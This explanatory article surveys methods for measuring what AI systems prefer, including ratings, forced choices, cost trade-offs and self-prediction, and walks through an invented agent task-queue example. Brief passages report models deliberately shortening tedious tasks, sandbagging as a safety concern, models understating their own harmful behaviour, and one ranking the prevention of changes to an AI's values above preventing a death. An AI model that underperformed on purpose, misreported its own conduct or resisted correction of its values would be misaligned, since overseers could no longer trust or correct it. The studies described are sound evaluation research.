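# Measuring How Much an AI System Values Different Rewards and Tasks, and Resolving Conflicts Between the Measures

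## What it means for an AI system to value one thing over another

Preference measurement for AI systems means finding out which tasks and outcomes a system favours when it has more than one option. Most of the research concerns large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to respond to prompts, and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The question becomes practical whenever someone gives an agent a mix of tasks. Suppose a company's agent has to alphabetise customer records, draft advertising copy and tell an applicant that his business plan will fail. Its operators need to know which of these jobs it will do carefully, which it will do carelessly and which it will decline.

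Tests of ability do not settle this, because an agent that can do all three jobs may still prefer one. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models from ten providers a series of choices between tasks. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These findings suggest that the company should look first at the customer records and the applicant.

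### Value as a disposition to act

The relative value of an option is how strongly a system is disposed to pursue it over another option. A disposition is visible only under suitable conditions, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile even though it hasn't broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire gives the example of a woman who craves a yellow mango but has none at home and won't go to the shops. She wants the mango even though she is doing nothing to get it. Similarly, one choice by a system is evidence about relative value, but inaction in one setting does not prove indifference.

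In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices and leaving mental states out altogether, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions, not patterns of behaviour or mental states. The dependence on beliefs matters a good deal for language models because the prompt supplies nearly all the information a model has about its options. If an evaluator rewords a task description, the model's choice may change while its underlying disposition stays the same.

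None of this requires the system to feel anything. Some philosophers hold that pleasure, rather than action, is the essence of desire, and on their view a record of choices would miss the essential part. An evaluator who wants to predict what an agent will do doesn't need to settle that dispute. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to describe behaviour and explicitly take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status.

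### Asking, choosing and bearing a cost

An instrument is a specific procedure for eliciting a preference, including its wording and scoring. Instruments fall into three groups based on what the system has to do.

The simplest way to find out what an AI system values is to ask it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked several of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about or work on. They asked a hundred times with each of three wordings and identified the recurring themes.

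Alternatively, the evaluator can give the system a forced choice, in which it must take one of the options offered. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a model might have to choose between sorting 20 words into alphabetical order and sorting 40. It names its choice on the first line of its reply and then does that job.

The remaining measures attach a penalty to an option and look for the level at which the system gives that option up. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine models play a text game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that number of points. With no penalty, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the stated pain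 was low and mostly gave them up once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain whatever its rating. These models are now old, but later studies have reused the design.

The distinction between stated and revealed preference applies across the families. A stated preference is what a system says it prefers when its answer has no consequences for it. A revealed preference is what its choices show when they do have consequences, such as having to do the task it picked. The game of points and pain measures stated preference, because a model that chose 3 received neither the points nor the pain. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured actual effort. It told models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often each model tried before giving up. Models made more attempts for recipients that they had separately said they liked.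 The correlation between stated liking and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so stated liking accounts for less than half of the variation in attempts for all three models.

Many papers use "revealed" more loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) defines a stated preference as a principle that a model endorses in general terms, and a revealed preference as the decision it reaches in a concrete scenario. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the same distinction. Wang and colleagues object, correctly, that a model describing what it would do about a runaway trolley is still answering a hypothetical question. A gap between principles and scenarios is worth knowing about, but it shows that a model's answers vary with the level of detail in the question, not what the model does when it has to act.

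### Order and strength

A ranking gives the order of the options but not the distances between them. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that knowing a mouse prefers one liquid to another does not show how much more it values the first. For the company with the mixed workload, a slight preference for advertising copy matters little, but a strong one may mean that the records never get done.

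One way to estimate the strength of a preference is to count how often each option wins. Wang and colleagues convert these counts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that one option beats the other. The gap between the kinds of question their models liked most and least was typically over 600 points, and a 600-point gap corresponds to the favourite winning about 97 times in 100. But frequency measures how consistent a choice is, which may have little to do with how much the chooser would give up for it. A shopper who sees the same jar at two prices a penny apart will take the cheaper one nearly every time, even though they would not cross the road to save a penny.

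The other way is to measure how much effort a subject will make to get each option. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* reports an experiment in which turkeys had to push through weighted doors to reach different kinds of flooring. The researchers recorded what share of the birds pushed the heaviest door and compared that with the effort the birds would make for feed. The two methods can give different results. For instance, rats on certain drugs work less for a food that they still prefer to another when neither requires work.

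The order and strength of a system's preferences don't show whether it wants any of the options. An agent may pick sorting over unit conversion every time, yet do neither if it can decline. *Social Priors* (2026) addresses this by letting the model opt out and setting the value of opting out to zero, so each task's score is relative to declining.

An even split between two options is even harder to interpret. Pfefferle and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice chose between almond milk and apple juice at the two ends of a T-shaped maze. The mice had strongly preferred almond milk in earlier tests, but in the maze they visited both arms equally and hardly drank. They still preferred one drink to the other, but the maze was a poor test of that preference. A language model that always picks the first option will also produce an even split if the evaluator shuffles the order.

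### Three meanings of reward

When a laboratory rat presses a lever for a food pellet, the pellet strengthens the habit of pressing, it is the outcome the rat works for, and eating it is something the rat would do anyway. In language models, these are three different things, and the word "reward" can mean any of them.

In machine learning, a reward is normally a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output and uses to adjust the model's parameters. This usually happens before any preference test begins, and the rewards used in training are a poor guide to what the model ends up preferring. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for completing tedious tasks, yet the models choose to shorten those tasks. They call such preferences emergent, meaning that the training objectives do not easily explain them. This is an inference, because they had no access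 to the models from before the later stages of training and so could not test where the preferences came from.

A reward can also be an outcome promised in a prompt. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a cause, such as saving lives in a particular country. They chose causes that each model had ranked high or low in an earlier choice test. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked cause 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work beat work done without that urging in 76.8% of comparisons.

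Lastly, the reward may be access to a task, as when a model picks the metaphors over the Roman numerals and then gets to write metaphors. This is the only one of the three that an evaluator can easily deliver during a test, by letting the model continue. Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore evidence against using promises as incentives, but it leaves open whether access to a preferred task would work.

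### From animals to language models

The methods for measuring what AI systems value are older than the systems. Operant psychology, the study of how consequences shape behaviour, contributed the lever-pressing experiment and the idea of a reinforcer, a stimulus that makes the response before it more likely. Economics contributed the interpretation of that experiment as a trade. In *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) describe the animal as bartering work for food, with the number of presses required as the price. According to the review *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, Marian Dawkins then brought this approach into animal welfare science to estimate what a good is worth to the animal. In one use of the method, explained in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*,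 a study of mice, a good is a necessity if consumption barely drops as the price rises, and closer to a luxury if consumption drops steeply.

A language model differs from these subjects in several ways that affect the tests. It has no body, and so no physiological needs for experimenters to manipulate. Pfefferle and colleagues' macaques had no water for the three hours before a drinking test, and Salamone and colleagues describe how feeding rats beforehand reduces their lever pressing. With animals, experimenters can thus raise or lower the value of a reward and check that their measure changes with it. Keeling and colleagues could not do this with language models, so they had to write pain and pleasure into the rules of a game. A language model also has no known equivalent of fatigue. Wang and colleagues use the length of a model's output as a proxy for effort, but concede that exertion,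 if models have any, may be something else. An evaluator who asks for 80 conversions instead of 40 therefore doubles the work without knowing whether it takes the model more effort. Even in rats, the breakpoint, which is the last work requirement an animal completes before it stops, does not measure the value of the reward alone, because it also falls when the experimenter places the lever higher.

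Animals and language models also differ in memory. An animal learns about its options by trying them, and Pfefferle and colleagues gave their mice 24 hours with each liquid before testing began. A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts it into the prompt. After asking the Claude models what they would like to talk about, Tagliabue and Dung let each one move as an agent between four virtual rooms and read letters on different themes. They first walked the agent through every room with a preview of each letter, then sent it an updated record of its recent actions at every step. The agent's history was therefore text that the software had assembled. An evaluator can return to exactly the same starting point as often as she likes, but she may mistakenly treat fifty runs of one model like tests of fifty rats, when they are repeated measurements of a single subject.

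A model's choices can also depend on wording. Keeling and colleagues also described the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Command R+ gave up points as the adjectives grew worse, then went back to collecting points at "excruciating". Animal experiments don't have this problem, because the strength of a shock doesn't depend on how it is described. The problem persists in newer models. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, presented the same 15 outcomes to eight models in five prompt formats. Among the models that gave enough usable answers, the order of preference depended heavily on the format.

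Developers train language models to follow instructions and finish tasks, and this difference complicates interpretation the most. Keeling and colleagues told the model that its goal was to maximise points, so a model that kept choosing 3 may have been following instructions. Likewise, an agent may persist with a long, dull job only because its training rewarded completion. Comparing behaviour under one fixed instruction helps. In the money-sending test, the instruction to send was the same for every recipient, so a general habit of persisting cannot explain why a model persisted more for some recipients than for others.

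### Three uses that need different evidence

Operators want to predict how a system will behave in use. For that purpose, the cause of a preference hardly matters. A preference that arose by accident in training counts as much as any other, provided it appears in use as well as in tests. To show that a measure predicts behaviour, its results must match behaviour observed separately. A measure may predict one kind of behaviour but not another. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences of five models predicted which causes they advised users to donate to and how often they refused to advise, but found no sign that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks.

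Safety researchers look for misaligned preferences, ones that conflict with what developers or users intend, so they need to know whether a preference caused the behaviour they observe. Slama and colleagues treat preference-driven behaviour as a likely precondition for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. If a model underperforms because the prompt told it to, that is evidence only that it follows instructions. Researchers therefore need evidence from settings where nobody asked the model to act on its preferences. They also need evidence of conduct that could do harm, because a consistent ranking can be harmless, as when a model stably prefers metaphors to temperature conversion.

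Of the uses of preference measurements, assessing possible welfare requires the most assumptions. Hung notes that Anthropic uses such measurements in two of its practices, interviewing models about their retirement and letting some Claude models end distressing conversations. To infer welfare from preferences, Tagliabue and Dung assume that a model can fare well or badly and that satisfying its preferences goes along with faring well, but their choice tests cannot establish either assumption. Keeling and colleagues add that the inference is weaker for language models than for animals, where similarities to the human nervous system can support it. Negative results are also hard to interpret because, according to Tagliabue and Dung, the system may lack the state in question or the test may be unable to detect it.

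## Choosing the behaviour to predict, the system to test and the options

Before running any tests, an evaluator has to choose a target behaviour to predict. This is something the system does outside the test that an observer can count. "The agent likes coding" is not a usable prediction, because almost any result could seem to confirm it.

In an invented example, a company's agent receives a queue with one task of each of three kinds: writing metaphors (W), debugging code (D) and sorting lists (S). The agent orders the queue itself, and the evaluator must predict which task it starts first. In one version of the queue, the agent can begin any task immediately. In the other, each task first needs 20 set-up steps, such as opening files and confirming settings. These steps are the same for all three tasks, so they don't directly favour any of them. But they make every task more work to start,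 and a test that predicts the agent's choice in the first version may fail in the second.

Even starting a task needs a definition. In the example, a task counts as started when the agent takes its first step on it, including a set-up step but not reading the descriptions. The agent might start with sorting just to get it out of the way, so the first task isn't necessarily its favourite. That is acceptable here because the evaluator wants to predict the order of the work, whatever the reason for it.

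She also needs data on the target behaviour that she does not use to design or score the tests. Otherwise she could adjust the scoring until it fits the queues she has already seen. In the example, she records 200 queues of each version and does not look at the results until she has made her predictions.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) separated their data in a similar way in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They fitted utility scores to a model's choices among 6,000 tasks. They then used 4,000 of the tasks to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts each task's score from the model's internal activity. They used another 1,000 to adjust the probe and tested it on the remaining 1,000, whose scores came from a separate round of choices. For Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.87. It was 0.83 on topics left out of the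 probe's training, which is the more relevant figure for an evaluator who expects new kinds of work. However, the reserved data were still choices between pairs of tasks, so these correlations don't show that the scores predict anything outside a choice test, and the evaluator in the example has to reserve actual queues.

Data reserved for calibration can also leak into the tests. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to change its choices. They measured the effect on 150 pairs of tasks, 38 of which contained a task from the pairs they had used for calibration. This overlap can hardly explain why the chance of choosing a task rose from about 1% to about 99%, but it would cast doubt on a small effect.

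### Weights, conversation or persona

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system under test. The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, has a mind. Their list of candidates is useful even to an evaluator with no interest in that question. It includes:

- the model itself, meaning its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts
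- a physical instance, meaning a piece of hardware running the model
- a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation
- a thread, meaning a conversation that may pass from one model to another
- a persona, meaning the character the model adopts.

The hardware rarely matters for predicting behaviour, because one server may handle many conversations at once and one conversation may move between servers. Threads matter if the company's service sends some requests to a standard model and others to a reasoning model, because a test of either model alone would cover only part of the agent's work. The conversation matters because it includes everything that has happened so far. An agent that has just spent an hour debugging may order its queue differently from one that has just started.

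A claim about the weights is the broadest and needs the most evidence, since the same weights can support very different personas. Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 between the task preferences of Gemma's default assistant persona and those of an "evil" persona created with a prompt. An evaluator who knew only the assistant's ranking could therefore predict almost nothing about the evil persona's.

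Most operators need a narrower claim. In the example, the system under test is one version of the model at the start of a conversation, with the company's system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and the same tools as the live agent. The tools matter because debugging is easier for an agent that can run code than for one that can only read it.

### How context and framing change the results

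A model's preferences can depend on the job it is doing, even when its persona stays the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of 50 outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, saving 100 elephants or preventing a death in a particular part of the world. They posed each choice as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They then fitted a separate set of utility scores for each of these five contexts, with "no change" fixed at zero.

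Dividing one outcome's score by another's, ignoring the sign, gives the exchange rate between them. If preventing a death scores 3 and receiving a million dollars scores 1.5, the model treats the first as worth twice the second. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. For the median pair, this ratio averaged 2.47 across the five models and was 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 2.47 compares the two most extreme of the five contexts, although Hung cites it as the amount by which exchange rates changed with context. The typical difference between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Some of the spread would appear even if context had no effect, because noise alone would make the five estimates differ.

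The order of the outcomes was more stable. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, because models almost always put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But 61% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two of the contexts, and most of the instability was within categories. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. W, D and S are routine tasks for a language model, so comparisons between them may be more like these unstable ones than like the comparison between saving a life and debt.

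Rewording the question had less effect than changing the context. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had, for instance, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. With Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30. Testing several wordings of a question therefore doesn't show that the answer will hold in another context. The bare question isn't a neutral baseline either, because in the experiment with 50 outcomes, its results differed from those in other contexts more than any except the Reddit post's. It is unclear whether context changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects, but this doesn't matter for prediction as long as the test context matches the one in which the model will be used.

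Framing can also reverse a result while the payoffs stay the same. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, used the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so a purely self-interested A would offer nothing. Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout recommended offers close to zero when prompted to advise Player A, but offered close to half when prompted to play Player A in the same scenario.

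When the researchers rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers moved towards zero, and both of the Llama 4 models they tested offered nothing. The models' reasoning suggests that their generosity in the original game came partly from recognising it and drawing on the academic literature about it. In another version, B chose which share to take, so an even split was both the fair offer and the self-interested one. Most models then offered about half whatever their role, which suggests that framing matters most when two considerations conflict. Most of these models were small and the money was imaginary, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current agents.

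Personas had less effect than framing in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues gave seven models the profiles of 60 fictional Americans, which explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other models. However, these personas, such as a secretary from Georgia, were much milder than an evil one, and the results for Gemma 3 show that even mild personas can affect a model's choices. The safest approach is to test the agent under the prompt it will actually have.

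### Options that differ in one respect

Suppose the agent does the metaphors first in most queues. If the metaphors take 50 words and the debugging takes 500, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent prefers metaphors or short tasks. A preference for short tasks is plausible, because Wang and colleagues' models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task. The evaluator therefore has to match the options on everything except the kind of work.

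In the example, she first runs each candidate task on its own. She keeps tasks for which the agent writes about 300 words and succeeds about nine times in ten, until she has 40 of each kind. Using many tasks keeps one unusually dull list from determining the result for sorting. The two kinds of task still won't match perfectly, because someone has to judge whether a metaphor works, while checking the order of a list takes no such judgement.

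Success rates matter because a model may avoid an option it expects to fail. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied the ultimatum game, which resembles the dictator game except that both players get nothing if B rejects the offer. Some models made offers that looked altruistic, but their reasoning showed they were allowing for the risk of rejection. Similarly, an agent that leaves debugging until last may do so because it expects the fix not to work. Its actual success rate is only a rough guide to what it expects, so the evaluator should also ask it to estimate its chances on each task.

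Requests can also be matched by topic. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request on the same topic. Any difference in how the tested model represented the two versions was unlikely to come from the topic, although the rewriting may have changed the length or tone.

Who benefits from an option can affect whether a model chooses it, which is easy to overlook. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 17.7% of the match-ups that included it when the update was for the model itself, and in 37.1% when the update was for "an AI assistant". Of the 384 comparisons between framings, 26 showed a significant change. Sixteen of those came from changing who received the update, and only three came from having the developers choose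 instead of the model. Araujo and Uhlig likewise found that models' choices depended on whether the other player was a human or an AI. In the W, D and S example, the same colleague requests all three tasks, needs them by the same time and receives all the results.

Matched tasks may not predict how the agent will handle its ordinary workload. If the company's real debugging jobs are much longer than its sorting jobs, a matched test shows only which kind of work the agent favours at equal length. The evaluator in the example uses matched tasks in the reserved queues as well. To predict what the agent will do in ordinary use, she would need a second set of queues with jobs of their usual length.

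### Settings and rules to fix before the run

The evaluator should next check that the system will answer the questions. Hung screened eight models with 50 trial questions each, having decided in advance to include any model that engaged with at least half of them. All eight passed, but in the main study Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and gave usable answers to only 63.3%. Another model, Hermes, gave usable answers to 37.1%, mainly because many of its replies were in the wrong format or exceeded the length limit. Hung had to leave both models out of the main analysis.

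A better screen would use the exact prompts of the main study, since refusals also vary with the instrument, and would count malformed and unfinished replies as failures. The pass mark should depend on how much missing data the analysis can tolerate. Refusals during the main study should stay in the results as a separate category, because refusing to sort a list is also behaviour that the evaluator may want to predict.

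Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also needs a fixed value. It can affect how consistently a model repeats a choice, and utility scores depend on that consistency. Varying temperature made little difference to which countries Llama-3.3-70B favoured in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. At a temperature of zero, repeating an identical prompt produces nearly identical replies, so 50 repeats provide little more information than one.

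Many models can also reason in writing before they answer, and studies differ in whether they allow it. Yazan turned reasoning off, while Trhlik and colleagues allowed a few hundred words. Hung left it on, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error whenever it was off. An evaluator who wants to predict what a live agent will do should copy the agent's temperature and reasoning settings, and shuffle the order of the options to limit position bias.

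Finally, before she sees the results, she should write down how she will analyse them. Hung recorded which set of outcomes would supply the main result, how to handle missing answers and what would count as finding nothing. These rules were in the study's own repository rather than an independent registry, which is weaker protection but much better than none. Such rules are especially important when a study makes many comparisons. Yazan points out that testing 32 qualities at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two significant results by chance, so the study used a stricter standard.

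In the example, the evaluator writes that she will use each test to predict which task the agent will most often start first in each version of the queue. She will separately count the queues in which the agent starts nothing. Even if the agent is equally likely to start either of two tasks first, how often it starts each one first in 200 queues can differ by more than ten percentage points by chance, so she will treat any gap of less than 15 points as a tie. She dates the file and gives a colleague a copy before running the first test.

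## Asking the system directly

An evaluator can ask a system directly to rate each option, rank the whole list, give an exchange rate between two options, or predict its own next choice. The table gives a prompt for each, using the tasks in the company's queue.

| Question | Sample prompt | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How much would you like to do the task below, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much)? Reply with a number only." | The mean rating of each option |
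| Ranking | "Put these 12 tasks in order, from the one you would most like to do to the one you would least like to do." | The mean position of each option |
| Exchange rate | "How many lists of 20 words would you sort in return for being given one function to debug?" | The number of lists |
| Self-prediction | "You are about to choose between the two tasks below. How likely are you to choose the first?" | A probability for each option |

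### Ratings and rankings

Rating tasks takes fewer questions than comparing them in pairs. The evaluator in the example can rate her 120 tasks with 120 questions, but she would need 7,140 to compare every pair. Each task also appears alone, so the system can't favour it for being listed first.

One problem with ratings is that a system may give nearly every task an 8, which hardly distinguishes between them. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) got finer scores by using the probabilities a model assigned to all ten digits instead of the one digit it would print. If a model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, its rating is 8.4. An evaluator who can't see those probabilities can ask several times and take the mean.

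Their experiment also casts doubt on what ratings measure. They asked eight small models to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were at every turn of 100 conversations, and compared the answers with readings from probes they had trained to detect the same four states in the models' internal activity. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose slightly on average while the probe readings fell. Where a rating and its probe were positively related, the probe reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading taken after it explained 13.6%. Asking the question had changed the internal activity, and asking about the length of the last reply changed it just as much. The ratings also tracked their own probes more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

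This is less of a problem for an evaluator comparing tasks, because she asks the same question about each one, and the question's general effect should be similar every time. But she shouldn't treat a high rating for "interest" as evidence of interest in particular.

Rankings prevent ties, which can be a disadvantage. A system that is indifferent between the last ten tasks on a list still has to put them in some order, and the ranking won't show that indifference. Long lists are also difficult. Slama and colleagues had 72 causes but asked for rankings of only 36, because the models couldn't handle all 72 in one query. As a check, they had the models alphabetize the same causes. The models did so almost perfectly, so they could follow the instructions. The alphabetical order was unrelated to the order of preference, so the models weren't simply listing the causes alphabetically when asked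 to rank them. The rankings also closely matched the models' pairwise choices.

### Exchange rates

An exchange rate would be more informative than a rating, because it expresses the strength of a preference as an amount of something else, but models are often unwilling or unable to give one. When Hung asked eight models for exchange rates between outcomes, 71.9% of the answers were usable and 8.6% were refusals. A cost ramp that described the costs in words produced 92.3% usable answers from the same models. Even usable exchange rates could be uninformative, because a model that gives the same answer every time doesn't rank any outcome above another. Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero on every item that Hung could score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 96% of them. Hung suggests asking for a number within fixed limits instead.

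Alternatively, the evaluator can name a price and ask for a yes or no, as economists often do when asking people to value something that has no market price. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies this approach to language models, using votes on a watershed programme that would raise taxes. If the answers reflect a valuation, the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. The newer and larger Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded clearly to price, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time, respectively, at $3,000.

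The evaluator could easily copy this check by asking whether the agent would sort one, five, 20 or 100 lists in return for a debugging task. If the agent agrees to every number, its answers reflect a habit of agreeing and don't show how much it values debugging.

### Predicting one's own choices

Unlike the other answers, a self-prediction can be marked right or wrong. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), the model predicts the first, second or third word of an answer it has yet to give. In another, it predicts how likely it would be to favour each side of an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning.

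Models predict their own choices very well when the prediction question is almost the same as the choice itself. Hung found a correlation of 0.99. Predictions about behaviour in other situations are far worse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, broken down by academic subject. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The models' predictions about themselves therefore seem to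 reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of the particular model.

Some of the failures looked like learned denials. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, although its actual rate varied between subjects. For harmful behaviours, models' predictions about themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about a generic AI agent. Asking models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour worked better, with a correlation of 0.22. A model can answer that question without estimating how often it would behave badly.

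There is some evidence that models can predict their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. However, all the models tested did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. In another experiment, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Such training is of limited use to an evaluator, because Blandfort and Pawar found that it also changes the behaviour, so the model partly describes how it behaved before the training.

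*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are also very poor at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances. It addresses this by letting the model query itself under those circumstances and see the actual answer. If an evaluator can easily give the model the actual choice, she has little reason to ask it to predict what it would choose.

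### Allowing the system not to choose

A system sometimes has no preference, but a forced choice can't record that. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 24 models and 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The values came from an earlier study, which drew them from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Lydia Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, noted in a blog post that the earlier study had compared stated and revealed rankings for only two models.

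To get each model's stated ranking, the researchers asked it to compare every pair of values in the abstract. They worded the question five ways, including which value should generally take priority when the two are in tension. They then ranked the values by the share of comparisons in which the model chose each one.

For the revealed ranking, the researchers gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. A language model had already labelled the values behind each action. For example, reporting a lie might support truthfulness, while leaving it unreported to save a life might support protection and care. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for those behind the other action. The researchers converted these wins and losses into Elo scores and then into ranks, which show "revealed" preferences only in the looser sense.

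When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two resulting rankings varied widely from model to model. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and the correlation also rose markedly across models. The models chose the new options for between 48.2% and 100% of their answers, so the forced version had often recorded priorities where the models, given the option, expressed none.

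The researchers next allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B rated the two actions equal about 70% of the time. With so few decisive choices left, a ranking of 16 values is unreliable, and so is any correlation based on it. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models' decisions contradict their principles.

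The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, with instructions to follow it strictly. This slightly improved the match for a few models but worsened it for many others, including all the Claude models. The lack of a reminder about stated priorities therefore doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

Requiring a model to choose a side can make it appear to have a preference that it may not have. For example, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether a model values lives in some countries more than in others. The model appeared to rank the countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but its scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

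But a neutral answer can hide a preference. A model may choose the midpoint because it was trained to sound impartial, and Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons between situations found patterns that contradicted the models' direct answers. To overcome models' reluctance to choose, Slama and colleagues started the model's reply with a statement of compliance, or told the model to start with one, and retried up to 100 times. They got valid answers in over 90% of trials, but this method makes it harder to tell how often the models would otherwise have declined to choose.

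The evaluator should therefore ask each question both with and without a neutral option, and report how often the system chose the neutral option. If the system chooses debugging over sorting in both versions, she has reasonable evidence of a stated preference. If it does so only when there is no neutral option, the preference is at best weak.

### Stated costs and the costs implied by decisions

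A system may also give a definite answer that doesn't match its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnoses, where a false alarm and a missed illness are not equally bad. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. Each model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

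The two answers together indicate how the model weighs the possible errors. If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, the expected costs are:

- (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, if the model diagnoses the condition
- p × the cost of a missed illness, if it rules the condition out
- the cost of deferral, if it defers.

Suppose a model never defers and switches from ruling the condition out to diagnosing it when p reaches 0.2. At that point the first two expected costs are equal, so 0.8 times the cost of a false alarm equals 0.2 times the cost of a missed illness. The model therefore treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Actual decisions are less regular, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that the model usually takes the option with the lowest expected cost. They then found the cost ratios that best explained its decisions.

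They also asked the models directly for the relative costs. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched those implied by each set of costs.

| Model | Match with stated costs | Match with costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

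All the models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated how bad deferral was. For diabetes, the values that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning stated predicted none of its decisions correctly. Asking about a specific patient instead of the condition in general helped two models slightly and made DeepSeek-R1 worse.

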